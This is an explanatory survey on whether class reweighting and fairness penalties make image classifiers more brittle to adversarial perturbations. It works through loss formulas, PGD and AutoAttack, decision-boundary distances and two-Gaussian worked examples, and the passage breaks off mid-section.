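# Do class-reweighted models become more brittle to adversarial perturbations? The evidence from decision boundaries

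## Class weights, adversarial perturbations and the decision boundary

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Engineers train it on labelled examples, and in most real datasets some classes have far more examples than others. Class reweighting is a classic correction for this imbalance that makes mistakes on rare classes count for more during training than mistakes on common ones. Adversarial perturbations are small changes that an attacker makes to an input so that the classifier gets it wrong. They work by moving the input across the decision boundary, the surface in the space of inputs where the predicted class changes. Reweighting can move this boundary, so it may also change how easily an attacker can cause an error.

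In *Imbalanced Adversarial Training with Reweighting*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) took two classes from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images, and kept 5,000 training images of one class and 50 of the other. In one of their pairings, the majority class is cats and the minority class is horses.

### Why training favours the larger class

A neural network computes a score, or logit, for every class and predicts the class with the highest one. Write $z_j$ for the logit of class $j$ and $y$ for the correct class. The usual training loss is the cross-entropy,

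$$\ell = -\log\frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} = \log\Big[1+\sum_{j\neq y} e^{z_j-z_y}\Big].$$

With two classes, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where the logit margin $m$ is the correct class's logit minus the other class's. The loss shrinks as the margin grows.

Training lowers the average of this loss over all 5,050 images, 99% of which are cats. A model that labelled every image a cat would be right on 99% of the training set but wrong on every horse. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, therefore judge models by the balanced error, which averages the error rates of the classes. The always-cat model has a balanced error of 50%, the same as random guessing.

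The preference for cats is also statistically correct, given the data. Cross-entropy training fits the probability of a class given an image, which is proportional to how common the class is times how typical the image is of that class. An image equally typical of cats and horses therefore still has fitted odds of 100 to 1 for cat.

The effect can be calculated with a formula from Wang and colleagues. Suppose each image is reduced to one number, normally distributed around +1 for cats and −1 for horses, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. If cats are $K$ times as common as horses and a mistake on a horse counts $\rho$ times as much as a mistake on a cat, the best boundary is at $\tfrac12\ln(\rho/K)$. When $K=100$ and there are no weights ($\rho=1$), the boundary is at −2.30, well past the centre of the horses, and the classifier gets about 90% of them wrong. A weight of 100 moves the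 boundary back to 0, where each class has an error rate of about 16%.

Real networks trained only on unperturbed inputs show the same asymmetry between classes. In *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, Cao, Wei and colleagues trained a model on film reviews in which negative reviews were scarce. It misclassified 2.9% of positive reviews and 70.8% of negative ones. Weighting the classes cut the error rate on negative reviews to 42.1% and raised the rate on positive reviews to 5.2%.

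### Weights, re-sampling, margins and logit adjustment

Reweighting multiplies the loss of each example by a factor $w_y$ that depends only on its class:

$$\ell_{\text{weighted}} = w_y\,\log\Big[1+\sum_{j\neq y} e^{z_j-z_y}\Big].$$

The simplest choice is inverse frequency, $w_y\propto 1/n_y$, where $n_y$ is the number of training examples in class $y$. Each horse then counts 100 times as much as each cat, and the two classes carry equal total weight.

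That can be too strong. Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, point to poor results from inverse-frequency weights on large, very uneven datasets. Their explanation is that images overlap: the five-thousandth cat probably resembles a cat already in the collection and adds little. They model a class as having $N$ distinct prototypes and count how many of these $n$ random examples would cover on average. The answer, the effective number of samples, is

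$$E_n=\frac{1-\beta^n}{1-\beta},\qquad \beta=\frac{N-1}{N},$$

and the weight is its inverse, $w_y\propto(1-\beta)/(1-\beta^{n_y})$. Setting $\beta=0$ gives no weighting at all, and letting $\beta$ approach 1 gives inverse frequency. For the cats and horses, $\beta=0.99$ makes a horse count 2.5 times as much as a cat, $\beta=0.999$ about 20 times and $\beta=0.9999$ about 79 times. "Reweighted" can therefore describe quite different interventions, and the size of the weight matters when comparing experiments.

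The focal loss, which is related to these methods, weights examples by difficulty instead of class size. It multiplies each example's loss by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct class (*Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem*, 2026). With $\gamma=2$, the loss on an example with $p=0.9$ is multiplied by 0.01.

Re-sampling changes how often each example appears, without changing the loss. If the training procedure draws each image with probability proportional to $1/n_y$, half of every batch will be horses on average. The expected loss then matches that of inverse-frequency weighting up to a constant, but the practical side effects differ. Over-sampling shows the network the same 50 horses repeatedly, which encourages it to memorise them. Under-sampling to 50 cats discards 4,950 images.

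Cao and colleagues found that class weights and re-sampling produced worse internal features than plain training early on, before the learning rate was reduced. They therefore proposed applying them only later in training.

Margin-based losses work differently. Cao and colleagues started from a theoretical bound on the balanced error for two classes whose training examples the model separates perfectly. If $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are the margins of the worst-placed example in each class, the bound grows with

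$$\frac{1}{\gamma_1\sqrt{n_1}}+\frac{1}{\gamma_2\sqrt{n_2}}.$$

Sliding the boundary between the classes without turning it keeps $\gamma_1+\gamma_2$ fixed, since what one class gains the other loses. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\gamma_1^2\sqrt{n_1}=\gamma_2^2\sqrt{n_2}$, so the best margin is proportional to $n^{-1/4}$. Their loss, known as LDAM, builds this in by subtracting a handicap from the correct logit during training:

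$$\ell_{\text{LDAM}}=-\log\frac{e^{z_y-\Delta_y}}{e^{z_y-\Delta_y}+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{z_j}},\qquad \Delta_y=\frac{C}{n_y^{1/4}}.$$

$C$ is a constant the engineer tunes. The horses' handicap is $100^{1/4}\approx3.2$ times the cats', so in the ideal two-class case about three quarters of the gap between the classes lies on the horses' side of the boundary.

Logit adjustment goes back to the 100-to-1 odds and removes them. If $\pi_y$ is the share of class $y$ in the training data, dividing the fitted probability by $\pi_y$ gives the probability that would hold if all classes were equally common. On the scale of logits, dividing means subtracting, so one can train a model as usual and then predict the class with the largest $z_y-\tau\log\pi_y$, where $\tau$ is a strength setting, normally 1. Alternatively one can build the offset into training:

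$$\ell_{\text{LA}}=\log\Big[1+\sum_{j\neq y}\Big(\frac{\pi_j}{\pi_y}\Big)^{\tau}e^{z_j-z_y}\Big].$$

Balanced softmax is another name for this loss at $\tau=1$, as *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) notes. The same work stresses that the loss assumes the training images of a class look like its test images. That assumption is hard to meet with only 50 images of horses. *Generalised Balanced Softmax* (2026) replaces the raw class shares with a ratio of average predictions from two models, one trained on the imbalanced data and one on balanced data.

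Menon and colleagues showed that most of these losses are cases of one formula,

$$w_y\,\log\Big[1+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{\Delta_{yj}}\,e^{z_j-z_y}\Big],$$

with a class weight $w_y$ outside the logarithm and a required margin $\Delta_{yj}$ inside it.

| Method | Horses compared with cats | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-frequency weights | Weight 100 times as large | Scales an example's gradient by a constant for its class and sets no margin |
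| Effective-number weights | Weight 20 times as large at β = 0.999 | Works like inverse frequency but discounts the overlap among images in large classes |
| Re-sampling | Each image drawn 100 times as often | Matches weighting on average but changes the contents of each batch |
| Class-margin loss (LDAM) | Required margin 3.2 times as large | Sets a margin from the size of the correct class alone |
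| Logit adjustment | Offset of +4.6 for horses, −4.6 for cats | Sets a margin from the sizes of both classes in each pair |

The distinction between weights and margins matters for a flexible network that already classifies every training image correctly, because multiplying a near-zero loss may change little, whereas a required margin directly alters where training tends to put the boundary. In theory, minimising the logit-adjusted loss with unlimited data also minimises the balanced error, which is not generally true of LDAM. On a ten-class version of CIFAR-10 with the same 100-to-1 imbalance, under ordinary training, Menon and colleagues measured a balanced error of 27.2% for plain cross-entropy and 22.3% for the logit-adjusted loss. For LDAM they quote 26.7% from Cao and colleagues. All three figures are for clean images.

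### Adversarial perturbations and adversarial training

A precise definition of an attack has to limit what the attacker may do. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) uses the standard definition. For an image $x$ that the model classifies correctly, an adversarial example is any valid image within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ that the model classifies as something else. The set of inputs within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ is the epsilon-ball around $x$, and the perturbation is the difference between the adversarial example and $x$.

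The shape of the ball depends on the norm used to measure distance. The $\ell_2$ norm gives the straight-line distance, while the $\ell_\infty$ norm gives the largest change to any single pixel value. Wang and colleagues use an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, so each colour value can change by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the most common way to search the ball. The attacker starts at the image, or at a random point near it, and computes how the loss would change with each pixel. Then the attacker moves every pixel a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the result back into the ball if it has left, and repeats:

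$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's parameters, $L$ is its loss and $\Pi$ is the projection back into the allowed region. The fast gradient sign method needs less computation because it takes a single step of size $\epsilon$.

If PGD turns up an adversarial example, the model is vulnerable at that image. If it turns up nothing, a better search might still succeed, so accuracy under attack is always an upper limit on true robustness. AutoAttack is Croce and Hein's attempt to tighten that limit with a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning:

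- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and climbs the cross-entropy loss;
- the same procedure climbing a ratio of logit differences, which stays the same when all logits grow or shrink together (a change of scale that can make ordinary PGD fail);
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and simply queries the model, up to 5,000 times.

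An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. When Croce and Hein ran them on more than 50 published models, the robust accuracy of 13 models was more than ten percentage points below the reported figure. Two-class experiments, such as the running example, need a modified version of the second attack because its ratio uses the third- and fourth-highest logits, which a cat-or-horse model does not have.

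Adversarial training turns the attack into a defence. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation $\delta$ that increases the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed images. In practice, the engineer runs PGD on each batch and updates the network on the results. The network has to classify every point in a ball around each image correctly, and Mądry and colleagues found that this takes a considerably larger network than classifying only the clean images. Their CIFAR-10 model kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks.

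Wang and colleagues add class weights to this scheme by multiplying each image's adversarial loss by its class weight. Because the weight is a positive constant, it does not change which perturbation is worst for a given network, only how much that perturbation counts in the update. Margins and offsets leave a choice, because the modified loss can be used in the attack, the update or both. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2021) tried these options in *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution* and saw a larger effect from changing the update. They obtained their main results this way.

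### The distance to the boundary

For a two-class model, let $f(x)$ be the horse logit minus the cat logit. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where $f(x)=0$. The distance from an image to the boundary is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines a classifier's robustness at a point as this distance.

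A linear classifier, $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$, has an exact formula for it. A perturbation $r$ reaches the boundary when $w\cdot(x+r)+b=0$, that is, when $w\cdot r=-f(x)$. The product $w\cdot r$ can never exceed $\|w\|_2\|r\|_2$ in absolute value (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so $r$ must have a length of at least

$$\frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_2}.$$

A perturbation parallel to $w$ achieves this minimum, so the shortest path meets the boundary at a right angle. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, the same argument holds with $\|w\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, in the denominator.

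If $w=(3,4)$ and $b=-5$, then $\|w\|_2=5$. A horse at $(2,1)$ has a score of $6+4-5=5$, so its $\ell_2$ distance from the boundary is $5/5=1$. The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary is $(-0.6,-0.8)$, which moves the horse to $(1.4,0.2)$. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the distance is $5/7$, or about 0.71. Multiplying $w$ and $b$ by ten would raise the score to 50 without changing either distance, so a large logit margin alone does not mean that the boundary is far away.

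The formula also shows how a class correction changes these distances. Suppose a cat sits at $(0,-1)$, with a score of −9 and a distance of 1.8 from the boundary. Full-strength logit adjustment adds $\ln 100\approx4.6$ to every score, which increases the horse's distance from 1 to 1.92 and reduces the cat's from 1.8 to 0.88. In a linear model, a correction that only shifts the boundary increases distances on one side by exactly as much as it reduces them on the other.

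Deep networks have curved boundaries and no such formula. The DeepFool algorithm approximates the network as linear at the current point, takes the shortest step to that approximate boundary, and repeats until the predicted class changes. On one ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, its perturbations averaged 2.3% of the length of the image vector. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do not guarantee that the perturbations are the smallest possible, and *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) confirmed that they often are not, since they did not meet the boundary at a right angle, as the shortest ones must. Distances measured this way are therefore probably somewhat too long.

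### Robust error and the meanings of "brittle"

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a model's failures under attack into two parts:

$$\text{robust error}=\text{natural error}+\text{boundary error}.$$

Natural error is the share of inputs the model gets wrong without any perturbation. Boundary error is the share of inputs it gets right but that lie within $\epsilon$ of the decision boundary, where an allowed perturbation can flip the prediction. Every input on which an attacker can obtain a wrong answer falls into exactly one of these groups, so the two shares sum to the total error under attack.

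Wu and colleagues report a realistic case, an adversarially trained network on long-tailed CIFAR-10 (a few large classes and several small ones) with no correction for class size. It classified 62.3% of clean images correctly and 28.2% under AutoAttack. Its robust error of 71.8% was the sum of a natural error of 37.7% and a boundary error of 34.2%, allowing for rounding.

Researchers use the word "brittle" loosely across all of this. Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, for example, define robust error, boundary error and distance side by side, and call a network more brittle when its predictions change under noise that a regular network withstands. So the claim that reweighting makes a classifier more brittle could mean any of three things:

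- **Higher robust error.** The model gives wrong answers on a larger share of all inputs once an attacker may perturb them. Mistakes on clean images count.
- **Higher boundary error.** A larger share of all inputs are ones that the model gets right but an attacker can flip. Mistakes on clean images do not count.
- **Shorter distance to the boundary.** The average perturbation needed to change the model's answer is smaller. This measure needs no $\epsilon$, and it includes images whose original answer was wrong.

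These measures can conflict even in the one-number model of cats and horses. With equal numbers of each at test time and $\epsilon=0.5$, weighting horses by 100 lowers robust error from 48% to 31%, but raises boundary error from 3% to 15% and halves the average distance from 2.35 to 1.17.

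## The view that helping weaker groups makes a model more brittle

Improving a classifier on the classes it handles worst may make it less robust. *On the Effects of Fairness to Adversarial Vulnerability*, by Tran, Zhu and colleagues (preprint 2022, conference paper 2024), argues that it does, because of where the correction puts the decision boundary. The paper studies fairness between groups, such as ethnic groups in a collection of face photographs, but in some of the experiments the groups are the classes. In the paper's theoretical model, the fairness method also works exactly like a class weight.

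### Equal error rates as a training goal

The fairness standard that Tran and colleagues use is accuracy parity. A model meets it if each group's error rate lies within a chosen tolerance of the overall error rate. To move a model towards this standard, they add a penalty to the training loss:

$$\min_\theta\; L(D)+\lambda\sum_a\big|L(D_a)-L(D)\big|.$$

Here $L(D)$ is the average loss on all the training data, $L(D_a)$ is the average loss on group $a$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives ordinary training. Increasing $\lambda$ reduces the differences between groups but raises the overall loss.

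### Two classes with unequal spread

Like the earlier model of cats and horses, the theory reduces each input to one number, but the two classes are now equally common and differ in spread. Horses follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation 1. Cats follow one with a higher mean $\bar\mu$ and standard deviation $K>1$, so $K$ is now the ratio of spreads instead of class sizes. The classifier labels everything above a threshold $\theta$ a cat.

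Real classes differ in difficulty even when they are the same size. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained an ordinary network on the full, balanced CIFAR-10 dataset, and it misclassified 11.3% of cats but only 1.8% of cars. They also compared ordinary and robust classifiers on a two-Gaussian model of this kind before Tran and colleagues, who added the fair classifier.

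Write $d=\bar\mu-\mu$ for the gap between the class means. A fair classifier has the same error rate on both classes, so its threshold must lie the same number of standard deviations from each mean. That gives

$$\theta_{\text{fair}}=\mu+\frac{d}{K+1}.$$

The natural classifier makes the fewest errors on clean inputs. Its threshold lies where the two bell curves cross, because moving it either way would add more errors in one class than it removed in the other:

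$$\theta_{\text{nat}}=\mu-\frac{d}{K^2-1}+\frac{K}{K^2-1}\sqrt{d^2+2(K^2-1)\ln K}.$$

The robust classifier makes the fewest errors under attack. An attacker with a budget of $\epsilon$ can push every horse up by $\epsilon$ and every cat down by $\epsilon$, which moves each class mean $\epsilon$ toward the other. The robust threshold therefore comes from the natural formula, with $\mu+\epsilon$ in place of $\mu$ and $d-2\epsilon$ in place of $d$.

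The first theorem (6.1 in the preprint, 1 in the conference paper) puts the three thresholds in order:

$$\mu+\epsilon\;\le\;\theta_{\text{fair}}\;\le\;\theta_{\text{nat}}\;\le\;\theta_{\text{rob}}\;\le\;\bar\mu-\epsilon.$$

It holds when $\epsilon$ is at most $d/2$ and $K$ is at most the smaller of $e^{(d-2\epsilon)^2/2}$ and $d/\epsilon-1$. These limits keep all three thresholds between the two means, even after the attack moves the means closer together.

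The natural classifier makes more mistakes on cats because more of them fall on the wrong side of the threshold. The only way to even out the error rates is to move the threshold towards the horses, which are clustered around their mean. An attack increases the overlap between the classes, and minimizing total errors then requires moving the threshold towards the cats, which protects the tightly packed horses but misclassifies more of the scattered cats. Tran and colleagues conclude that fairness and robustness move the threshold in opposite directions. It follows that the fair classifier has the highest robust error and the robust classifier the lowest, with the natural classifier in between. The same order holds for boundary error under somewhat tighter limits on $\epsilon$ and $K$.

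Adversarial training on real images also shows this conflict, because making a model more robust can reduce its accuracy much more on some classes than on others. When Xu and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network, its error on unperturbed images rose by 23.5 percentage points for cats but only 4.3 for cars.

### A worked example

Suppose the means are −1 and +1, cats are twice as spread out as horses ($K=2$), and the attacker's budget is $\epsilon=0.2$. The theorem then covers any $K$ up to about 3.6. The formulas give the following results, with averages over equal numbers of cats and horses.

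| | Fair | Natural | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | −0.33 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| Natural error, average | 25.2% | 23.0% | 23.1% |
| Boundary error, average | 5.0% | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Robust error, average | 30.3% | 27.0% | 26.8% |
| Robust error, horses (easier class) | 32.0% | 15.0% | 11.6% |
| Robust error, cats (harder class) | 28.5% | 38.9% | 42.0% |
| Average distance to the boundary | 1.45 | 1.53 | 1.57 |

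The fair classifier does worst on every average, but the gap is fairly small. About two thirds of its increase in robust error over the natural classifier comes from extra mistakes on clean inputs. The rest, about one percentage point, comes from additional inputs that it classifies correctly until an attacker perturbs them.

The averages also don't show how much error shifts from one class to the other. Moving from the natural to the fair threshold cuts the cats' robust error from about 39% to 29% and more than doubles the horses'. Even the cats' boundary error falls slightly, from 3.8% to 3.3%. So in this model, the class that the correction is meant to help becomes harder to attack, and all the added error is in the other class. Whether the fair classifier counts as "more brittle" depends on whether the average or the worst-off class matters more. Under attack, the worst class's error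 rate is 32.0% with the fair classifier and 38.9% with the natural one.

### The fairness penalty as a class weight

The third theorem (6.5 in the preprint, 3 in the conference paper) gives the threshold for any strength of penalty. It is the natural threshold with one change, which is that $\ln K$ becomes

$$\ln\left(K\cdot\frac{1-\lambda}{1+\lambda}\right).$$

A class weight has the same effect. If a mistake on a cat costs $w$ times as much as a mistake on a horse, the best threshold lies where the horses' curve crosses $w$ times the cats' curve, and $\ln K$ becomes $\ln(K/w)$. The penalty therefore amounts to giving cats a weight of

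$$w=\frac{1+\lambda}{1-\lambda}.$$

This is easy to see from the objective. While cats have the higher error rate, penalising the gap between the classes adds to the cost of mistakes on cats and subtracts from the cost of mistakes on horses. (The penalty as printed above sums the deviations of both groups, which would put $2\lambda$ in place of $\lambda$ in this formula. The difference only changes the scale of $\lambda$.)

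The two error rates are equal when $w=K$, because the logarithm is then zero. For $K=2$, that means a weight of 2 on cats, or $\lambda=1/3$. Any stronger penalty leaves the threshold at −0.33, because moving it further would make the error rate higher for horses than for cats. A fixed class weight has no such limit, so a weight of 3 would move the threshold to −0.83 and raise the horses' natural error to 43%.

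Xu and colleagues use the same connection in their training procedure. It measures each class's error on held-out images and raises the weight of any class whose error exceeds the average by more than a set tolerance.

The equivalence makes the theory relevant to class reweighting, but the theory assumes that the classes are equally common, so its weight of $K$ corrects only for difficulty. Engineers usually set class weights by class size. When classes differ in both size and difficulty, a size-based weight may move the boundary towards the robust threshold, as it did in the earlier equal-spread example.

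If cats in the running example are both twice as spread out and 100 times as common as horses, unweighted training would label everything a cat, for a robust error of 50% on a balanced test. Inverse-frequency weighting, which gives horses a weight of 100, would put the threshold at 0.24 and lower the robust error to 27.0%. Equal error rates would require a weight of only 50 and give a robust error of 30.3%. If the rare class were instead the more spread-out one, robust error would be 38.9% without weights, 27.0% with a weight of 100, and 30.3% with the weight of 200 needed for equal error rates. In both cases, correcting for class size lowers robust error, but then adjusting the weight to equalize error rates raises it.

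### Average distance and the median

Tran and colleagues regard distance to the boundary as the main link between fairness and vulnerability. In the one-number model, an input's distance is $|x-\theta|$. They state in their second theorem (6.4 in the preprint, 2 in the conference paper) that the average distance is largest for the robust classifier and smallest for the fair one. No other threshold between the two means has a smaller average distance than the fair threshold.

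This happens because, with equal class sizes and equal error rates, the classifier mistakes as many horses for cats as cats for horses, so half of all inputs lie on each side of the threshold. The fair threshold is therefore the median of the data, and the median of any set of numbers minimises the average distance to them. The same would hold for any two equally common classes, whatever their shapes or spreads.

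This average includes misclassified inputs, so a cat far on the horse side of the boundary raises it, even though an attacker doesn't need to change that cat. If misclassified inputs are given negative distances, the average in the worked example is exactly 1 for all three classifiers, because moving the threshold toward one mean moves it away from the other by the same amount. Among correctly classified inputs, the average distance is 1.64 for both the fair and the natural classifier.

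Boundary error still rises under the fair classifier because its threshold lies in a denser part of the data, where more inputs are within 0.2 of it. The theory's conclusion about vulnerability therefore does not depend on the average distance, which seems an indirect measure of how many inputs are that close.

### Experiments on image networks

To see whether the pattern extends beyond one-dimensional models, Tran and colleagues trained networks on three image datasets:

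- UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, with either ethnicity (five categories) or age (nine bands) as the label;
- Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing;
- CIFAR-10.

The classes served as the protected groups on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The networks were a small one with three convolutional and three fully connected layers, and two larger standard ones, VGG-13 and ResNet-50. Most of the attacks used RFGSM, a variant of the fast gradient sign method that starts with a random step.

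One illustration in the paper compares how a regular network and a fair one estimate the ages of a child and a woman in her fifties. On the clean photographs, the fair network gets both right, while the regular network puts the woman in her thirties. The attack changes both of the fair network's answers and neither of the regular network's. The child's photograph shows a clear loss of robustness. The comparison is less clear for the woman, because the regular network was already wrong about her age. Her photograph adds to the fair network's boundary error, but both networks get her age wrong under attack.

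As $\lambda$ increased, the differences between groups shrank on both UTKFace tasks and on CIFAR-10, but natural and boundary errors rose and the measured distance to the boundary fell sharply. On the UTKFace ethnicity task, Tran and colleagues compared VGG-13 networks with $\lambda$ at 0, 1 and 2 and reported boundary errors up to 9% larger for the fair models. Read literally, that is a relative increase, which would take a boundary error of 20% to 21.8%, but they do not state this explicitly in the conference paper.

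They found similar results for methods that minimise the loss of the worst-off group instead of penalising differences. The two-Gaussian model gives some reason to expect this. Moving the threshold raises one class's error and lowers the other's, so the larger error is smallest where the two errors are equal, which is also the fair threshold.

These experiments are evidence that a strong fairness penalty can make an ordinarily trained network easier to attack. They are weaker evidence about class weights, for three reasons.

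First, the penalty can give stronger groups a negative weight at these settings. If the groups are equal in size and $m$ of the $G$ groups have an above-average loss, each remaining group has an effective weight of $(1-2m\lambda)/G$ in the objective as printed, which is negative for any $\lambda$ above 0.5. On CIFAR-10 with $\lambda=1$ and five classes on each side of the average, each weaker class would have a weight of 1.1 and each stronger class a weight of −0.9. Training would then raise the loss on the stronger classes until the gap closed. Inverse-frequency weights cannot do this because they are always positive. Some of the rise in natural and boundary error may therefore come from making strong classes worse, which ordinary reweighting does only indirectly.

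Finding the true distance from an input to the decision boundary takes a lot of computation for a deep network, so Tran and colleagues used the difference between the two highest predicted probabilities instead. A network that becomes less confident will score lower on this measure even if its boundary has not moved.

Boundary errors are also less informative under strong attacks. Xu and colleagues' ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network had a robust error of 100% in every class under PGD with the usual limit of 8/255. When an attack can flip every correct answer, robust error cannot rise, so each additional natural error lowers the boundary error by the same amount. A fairness penalty can therefore increase an ordinary network's boundary error only under attacks that fail to flip some correct answers. For such networks, the choice between fair and regular training probably matters little against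 a capable attacker with that perturbation limit.

### Adding fairness to adversarial training

Adversarially trained networks have more robustness to lose. Tran and colleagues combined adversarial training with a fairness penalty, again on the UTKFace ethnicity task. They trained on the clean loss, the loss on PGD-perturbed images and the penalty, which compared the groups' losses on clean images. Larger perturbations during training lowered robust error at every fairness setting they tried, but raised natural error considerably. A stronger penalty reduced the differences between groups. Tran and colleagues take these results as a sign that accuracy, fairness and robustness are hard to achieve together. The results also suggest that adversarial training still works with a fairness penalty.

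Earlier experiments by Xu and colleagues show the effect of weights in this setting more directly, because they report natural, boundary and robust error for both the average and the worst class. The experiments compared standard adversarial training with a version that adjusts class weights separately for natural and boundary error, based on each class's measured error rather than its size. The attack was PGD at 8/255. The results below are for a tolerance of 5%.

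| | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, reweighted | SVHN, standard | SVHN, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average robust error | 56.4% | 57.6% | 46.4% | 46.1% |
| Worst-class natural error | 33.8% | 22.5% | 19.8% | 13.3% |
| Worst-class boundary error | 55.9% | 54.2% | 53.9% | 56.4% |
| Worst-class robust error | 82.7% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 69.7% |

SVHN is a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street. On both datasets the worst class became more robust overall, mainly because the network classified more of its clean images correctly. Its boundary error hardly changed. The average robust error rose by about a percentage point on CIFAR-10 and fell slightly on SVHN. With a looser tolerance of 7%, the CIFAR-10 average fell to 54.0%. The two-Gaussian theory predicts a consistent rise in average robust error, which did not occur in these networks, but the weakest class did improve, as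 in the worked example.

Xu and colleagues also raised the weight on boundary error for a single class, deer, in steps to 4.5 times the weight for the other classes. Boundary error for deer fell, but natural error rose. Reweighting here mostly replaced one type of error with another within the same class.

### The ramp loss

Tran and colleagues propose a remedy that follows from their account of the boundary. The usual losses have no upper limit, so a misclassified input far from the boundary can have a very large loss. A class with many such outliers has a high average loss, and the fairness penalty then moves the boundary a long way to reduce it. They suggest replacing the usual loss with the ramp loss,

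$$\ell_{\text{ramp}}=\min\big(1,\max(0,\,1-y f(x))\big),$$

where $y$ is +1 or −1 and $f(x)$ is the classifier's score. The product $yf(x)$ is positive when the answer is right. For an input that is badly wrong, with $yf(x)=-5$, the logistic loss is about 5 and the exponential loss about 148. The ramp loss is 1, the same as for an input that is only just wrong.

In the two-Gaussian model, the fair classifier trained with the ramp loss had lower robust error than those trained with the logistic or exponential loss. On UTKFace, networks with a fairness penalty had lower natural and boundary errors with the ramp loss than with cross-entropy. This suggests that part of the measured brittleness comes from combining a fairness penalty with an unbounded loss, rather than from equal error rates themselves. Some brittleness would remain in theory, because the worked example counts errors directly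 and involves no outlier effect.

The ramp loss is flat wherever $yf(x)$ is negative, so inputs that the model misclassifies have zero gradient and do not influence the next update. Class weights cannot change that, because they only multiply the gradient. This could be a serious problem for a rare class that the model mostly misclassifies.

### How later work uses the result

Some later work makes broader claims about fairness and robustness than these experiments support. *Causality-Aided Trade-off Analysis for Machine Learning Fairness* (2023) calls trade-offs between the two "inevitable". It argues that methods for improving fairness usually have a large effect on a model's performance, and it reports many trade-offs in its tests. This is reason to expect trade-offs often, but it does not show that every fairness method must have one.

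Other researchers find that the two goals can support each other. Chai, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Alignment between Fairness and Accuracy*, study attacks meant to widen the differences between groups and attacks meant to cause errors. They find that training against one kind also helps against the other. This is compatible with the results of Tran and colleagues, who equalised error rates on clean inputs only. *To be Robust and to be Fair* (2023) makes the related point that enforcing fairness in training does not necessarily keep a model fair under attack. In the worked example, the fair classifier has the same error rate on both classes when inputs are clean, but error rates of 32.0% and 28.5% when they are perturbed.

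A separate argument concerns rare classes. In *SoK*, a survey of how defences for machine learning interfere with one another, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) note that networks are more likely to memorise examples from the tail of a long-tailed dataset, and that memorised examples lie closer to the decision boundary. If reweighting encourages memorisation, it could make rare-class images easier to perturb across the boundary. The argument is plausible, but it concerns individual training images, and the two-Gaussian model does not include memorisation.

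Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, writes that giving underrepresented groups more influence can make those same groups more susceptible to adversarial attacks. This claim needs particular care because in one of the two works he cites for it, the study by Xu and colleagues, reweighting lowered the worst class's robust error.

The other paper, *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (Chang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), is about a different kind of attack, in which the attacker adds examples to the training data but doesn't change the inputs at test time. Chang, Nguyen and colleagues trained logistic regression models, some with a fairness constraint, on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, and on Adult, a dataset that includes people's gender. When the attacker added examples equal to 20% of the clean COMPAS data, the accuracy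 of the fair models fell close to that of a model that always gives the same answer. The fair models were noticeably less robust to this attack than the unconstrained ones.

The attack works because a fairness constraint gives more weight to each example from a small group. The most effective version placed most of its examples in the smallest subgroup, and equalising the error rates then lowered the model's accuracy elsewhere. The majority group, which the constraint was not meant to help, lost more accuracy than the minority on the fair models, while the minority lost more on the unconstrained models. Chang and colleagues therefore identify a real danger in giving a few examples a great deal of influence, but the danger comes from corrupted training data.

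## The view that class weights hardly move the boundary of a network that fits its data

The two-class models so far assume that cats and horses overlap, so every boundary misclassifies some of each, and a class weight changes which mistakes training penalizes more heavily. A large neural network, however, can often classify every training image correctly. It then can't reduce training mistakes on one class by accepting more on the other, so a class weight may have very little influence on where the boundary ends up. If so, an ordinarily trained network should be about as brittle with weighting as without it.

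### Why weights fade during training

Suppose a linear classifier can separate all the training cats from the training horses. Let $R$ be the length of its parameter vector, so an image at distance $d$ from the boundary has a logit margin of $Rd$. Once every image is on the correct side, multiplying all the parameters by a constant above 1 leaves the boundary in place and lowers the loss on every image. The loss therefore has no minimum at any finite $R$, and gradient descent keeps increasing $R$.

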